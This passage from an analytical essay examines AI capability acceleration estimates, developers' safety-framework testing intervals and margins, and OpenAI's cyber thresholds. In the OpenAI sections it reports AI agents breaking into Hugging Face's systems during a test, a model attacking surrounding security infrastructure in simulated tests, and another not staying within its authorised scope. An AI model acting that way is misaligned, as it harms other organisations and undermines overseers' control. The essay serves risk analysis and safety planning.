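Much of the case for a steeper trend rests on models that Anthropic had not released, including three that METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

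Dprkay tested the same idea by redrawing METR's graph. A jump at Mythos alone did not fit the data, but a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. On this reading, progress sped up and there was also a jump at Mythos, so a single straight line through the whole period counts part of the jump as faster progress. The analysis is informal, uses only a handful of points and leaves out the smaller Sonnet models.

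The unreleased models may also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay suspects they are different checkpoints from the same initial training. Their scores differ from the public models' by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

Later estimates have stayed near or below the bottom of the range that Anthropic reported in April. Thezvi cites at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. These estimates cover different periods, but none supports a ratio near 4. The highest April figures probably came from fitting a line to a short period that contained a single jump.

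### Objections to the new slope

A ratio can also be high because the earlier rate was low. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic may have been catching up. On Epoch's public index, progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Most of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. This later acceleration may be a delayed effect of the same large-scale reinforcement learning that sped up OpenAI's progress.

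METR's own results give this objection some support. METR lists Anthropic's unusually low earlier growth rate among the reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. Bot Mutiny reports that the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

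A change in who leads can also make an industry-wide trend look steeper. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. This could happen even if neither company's growth rate changed.

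If Anthropic was only catching up, its new rate should level off once it has adopted the methods its rivals already use. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the rate could keep rising as the assistants improve. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in this conclusion. A few more models at a steady slope would fit either explanation, since diminishing returns to research could offset the help from better assistants.

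The index's faster rise may also exaggerate how much more useful the models have become, because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such benchmarks overstate what models can do in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research task that models completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. His argument uses little if any data from Anthropic, so it does not contradict METR's figure for benchmark scores. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks as a limitation of its study, but also cites evidence that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

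Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models and conclude, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are both improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. If most benchmarks are too easy for new models, as they were for Mythos Preview, an index based on them will have wide error bars, and forecasters will struggle to tell a jump from a change of slope.

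## Safety thresholds that assume warning before a dangerous level is reached

Developers have to choose safeguards for new models before anyone can tell a one-off jump from a steeper trend. Several have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Developers test their models at intervals and prepare the safeguards as the results approach a threshold. This works only if at least one test falls after the first warning signs and before the model reaches the threshold, so it depends on how much an ability can grow between tests.

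### Testing intervals and what replaced them

The first frameworks measured the interval in effective compute, computing power adjusted for better training methods. A technique that halves the computing power needed for a given result counts as doubling effective compute. Under its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic had to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer: a model that had just set off a warning test should still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because the buffer was wider than the testing interval, another test should have taken place before the model became dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

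Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

The buffer proved hard to establish. In an October 2024 review, included in its public history of the policy, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). It could not predict the margin with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. After finishing one round of tests three days late, the company extended the time limit from three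 months to six and kept the fourfold trigger.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the fixed multiple. Under the July 2026 version, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes an analysis of any model it releases that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both triggers depend on Anthropic's judgement of a model that already exists.

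Anthropic has also changed the promise behind the tests. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It therefore recommends the strictest safeguards for the whole industry but says it cannot promise to follow them alone.

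Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests every frontier model it plans to release, agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. It also tests minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable, but someone has to notice the increase first. During development, OpenAI tests a checkpoint if its forecasts and threat models suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, so a surprising gain is the kind least likely to prompt a test.

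In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind also replaced the numerical rule with alert thresholds on its early-warning tests. These are meant to show when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of testing. To set one, the company has to estimate how fast the ability could grow between rounds.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, covers both forecasts and margins. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to estimating when they will have a model above the highest risk tier their models have reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training computation or stage of development.

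When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that allows for capability gains after the test, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The code does not specify the size of the margin, so each company has to justify its own. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document on how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

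### How the margin depends on steepness

Suppose that a model's success rate on a dangerous task follows an S-curve:

p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(-(x - m)/s))

Here x is the number of doublings of computing power, m is the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time, and s is the scale parameter, with smaller values making the curve steeper. Raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 440 times as much computing power if s = 2, but only 4.6 times as much if s = 0.5.

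The odds of success, p/(1 - p), grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) with every s doublings of computing power. Suppose the success rate is 5 per cent, so the odds are 1 to 19, and computing power then increases fourfold, which is two doublings. If s = 2, the odds rise to about 1 to 7, a success rate of 12.5 per cent. If s = 0.5, the odds are multiplied by e⁴ (about 55) and rise to nearly 3 to 1, a success rate of 74 per cent.

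The three intervals in the early frameworks would give these results at the next test:

| Increase between tests | Next result if s = 2 | Next result if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 8% | 28% |
| Fourfold | 12.5% | 74% |
| Sixfold | 16% | 90% |

The result of 5 per cent is the same on both curves, so the developer cannot tell from it how soon to test again. If the dangerous level is a 50 per cent success rate, a model at 5 per cent would reach it after a 59-fold increase on the gentle curve and a 2.8-fold increase on the steep one. An alarm at 5 per cent would therefore leave far more than a sixfold buffer on the gentle curve, but much less on the steep one, where the model could pass the dangerous level before the next test at a fourfold increase.

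The developer can instead keep the fourfold interval and set the alarm low enough that the next model cannot pass 50 per cent. The required level depends heavily on s:

| Scale parameter s | Alarm level | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 10 |
| 1 | 12% | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | about 165 |
| 0.25 | 0.03% | about 9,000 |

Two test results are enough to estimate s, but the estimate may be poor. If a model succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts and its successor, with four times the computing power, succeeds in 5 of 100, the curve predicts 22 per cent for the next model. But the older model's true rate could easily be 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent and still produce one success in 100 attempts. Even if the newer model's true rate is exactly 5 per cent, the forecast would be 73 per cent in the first case and only 8 per cent in the second. If the older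 model were tested 10,000 times and succeeded in 1 per cent of attempts, the forecast would narrow to between about 19 and 26 per cent.

More attempts improve a forecast only if the success curve keeps the same shape. On the programming puzzles of Sun and colleagues, success stayed flat for a long stretch and then climbed suddenly, so an extrapolation from the early results could have been badly wrong.

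### OpenAI's two cyber thresholds

OpenAI's models reached two cybersecurity thresholds within about seven months. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Models at both levels need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

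In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of tests, it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, was Critical. It had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released it two days later.

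Existing tests were of limited use for this decision. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws while doing it. In work led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

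The tests gave OpenAI 27 days of warning before release but no warning before the model existed, although the rules for Critical models apply during development. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI was responding both to Astra's test results and to a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test.

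In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the rewriting was still in progress on 18 August. OpenAI kept closer to its plan in biology, describing its preparations in June 2025 while its models were still approaching the High level.

Steady progress could have crossed both cyber levels in seven months because the levels are broad descriptions, so the speed of the crossings does not prove that the underlying ability jumped. But a fast, steady rise may leave no more time to prepare safeguards than a jump would.

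The Hugging Face incident exposed another weakness in relying on thresholds. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had designated no earlier model as Critical, so agents using models below that level had already compromised another company's systems. Knowing the agents' capabilities would not have been enough to predict this behaviour.

Dispositions can also change between models. OpenAI later tested whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard cyber task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September that this model had not reliably stayed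 within its authorised scope in internal tests. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model's disposition.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models have reached the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. In April, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview, but with less confidence than for any earlier model, according to the model's system card. Its most objective tests were too easy, so it had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, it had also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

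In May 2026, METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report that had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Earlier METR research had shown that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

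METR's other main objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate research fully. If so, the danger could grow while the model still failed a test of full automation. METR recommended reporting other evidence that could show earlier where AI progress was heading.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. This evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion about the model but not the method Anthropic used to reach it, because a developer does not yet have such evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

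The July policy does cover acceleration before full automation. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A doubling in the speed of progress, observed or expected, also meets the threshold if it is plausibly due to automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. However, measuring a change in speed takes several models, and METR's October estimate for Anthropic's models was too imprecise to settle whether the rate had doubled. Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

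### The argument over continuity

Well before these cases, researchers disagreed about how far to rely on gradual progress. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictable losses encourage companies to invest in larger models, while the specific abilities of those models remain hard to foresee. One of their examples was GPT-3's sudden gain in arithmetic, which Schaeffer and colleagues later attributed largely to how the answers were scored. Ganguli and colleagues also argued that abilities can be hard to foresee even without sudden jumps, because a language model accepts almost any request. Developers therefore cannot test everything it might do, and users may discover an ability long after it first appeared.

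Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, argued that more of the same thing can produce a different kind of behaviour. For example, a small piece of uranium is fairly harmless, but enough of it packed together starts a chain reaction. He cited grokking and learning from examples in a prompt as similar changes in neural networks, and expected more of them. But in *Empirical Findings Generalize Surprisingly Far* (2022), he argued that many results from earlier networks still hold for much more capable ones. On this view, experiments on current models are useful, but developers should not assume that the next model will only be a somewhat better version of the last.

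*A Central AI Alignment Problem* (Soares, 2022) predicted a more dangerous kind of surprise, in which an AI system at some point begins to generalise well across many fields at once, but the training that made it behave well does not generalise as far. Soares argued that good reasoning works in every field and reality corrects mistaken beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a system whose goals differ from its designers'. His main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it produced intelligence general enough to take humans to the moon, but people also used that intelligence to invent contraception, which lets them have fewer children.

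Christiano set out the case for mostly continuous progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be very useful. When many well-funded groups compete, they are unlikely to leave a large and easy improvement for one of them to find suddenly. Big jumps are more likely in areas where few people have tried.

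He had also answered the argument from evolution. Natural selection had not favoured technological ability in chimpanzees, so a small biological change could produce a large gain once selection began to favour it. AI developers work directly to make their systems useful, so they should make most of the intermediate gains.

This argument is strongest for abilities that developers value and measure. It is weaker for a dangerous ability that arises as a by-product of training for something else, because developers may not be tracking the intermediate stages. It also does not directly answer Soares's concern about goals, since a system can become more useful at every step without behaving more reliably in new situations.

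The two sides also made claims about different things. Christiano's best-known prediction was that world economic output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Such growth could be smooth even if one model's success rate at a dangerous task rose from 5 to 74 per cent between one test and the next. Averaging progress over many companies and abilities can hide jumps in individual abilities, as averaging the loss can. Safety frameworks need a narrower kind of continuity, in which each dangerous ability grows slowly enough for one developer's tests to detect it before it reaches a dangerous level.

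### Ways to get more warning

One remedy is to run harder tests earlier. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, recommends preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests a developer could in principle run and use for key decisions. In one example, a model guides an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such tests are expensive, but they provide a backstop if capabilities advance quickly. They also give designers of cheaper tests a clear standard, which is that a model that fails the cheaper test should almost certainly fail the limit eval.

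Harder tests would help developers assess models like Mythos Preview, for which existing tests are too easy. But if every model fails a harder test, developers would need to score its steps separately or run it enough times to detect rare successes.

Fine-tuning can also bring an ability out early. Snell and colleagues used it to forecast as far ahead as one testing interval under Anthropic's earlier policy, though using it on a dangerous ability is itself risky. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked other basic techniques for drawing out ability, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower limit on what users might later achieve.

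Testing during training shortens the interval between tests without changing the size of the final model. If s = 0.5 and the developer tests after every 1.41-fold increase in computing power instead of every fourfold increase, successive success rates would be 5, 12.5, 28, 51 and 74 per cent, so the developer could stop after the third or fourth test. Internal precursors, such as the attention head that forms before a model can copy from context, might give earlier warning of abilities whose mechanism researchers understand.

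Tests on a checkpoint can still understate the finished model's abilities, because later reinforcement learning and better tools may add a lot to them. Some tests also take too long to repeat. Anthropic ran its automated weapons tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and reported the highest score on each test. But it ran the slower trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot, after automated tests suggested that this snapshot's relevant abilities were comparable to the final model's.

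Wider margins need no new science, but they can be very expensive if the curve turns out to be gentle. In the S-curve example, a developer who prepares for s = 0.5 sets the alarm at 1.8 per cent. If s is really 2, the alarm goes off when reaching the dangerous level would still take 256 times as much computing power. The developer would then pay for strong safeguards through several generations of harmless models, while competitors might not. A more practical approach is to start with a wide margin and narrow it only when repeated tests show that the ability is growing slowly.

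Developers can also use safeguards that do not depend on a forecast. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI did not monitor all of its training and test runs that used tools. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access, monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These measures can contain an unexpected ability during training. Isolation offers less protection after release, because a released model needs access to the outside world to be useful.
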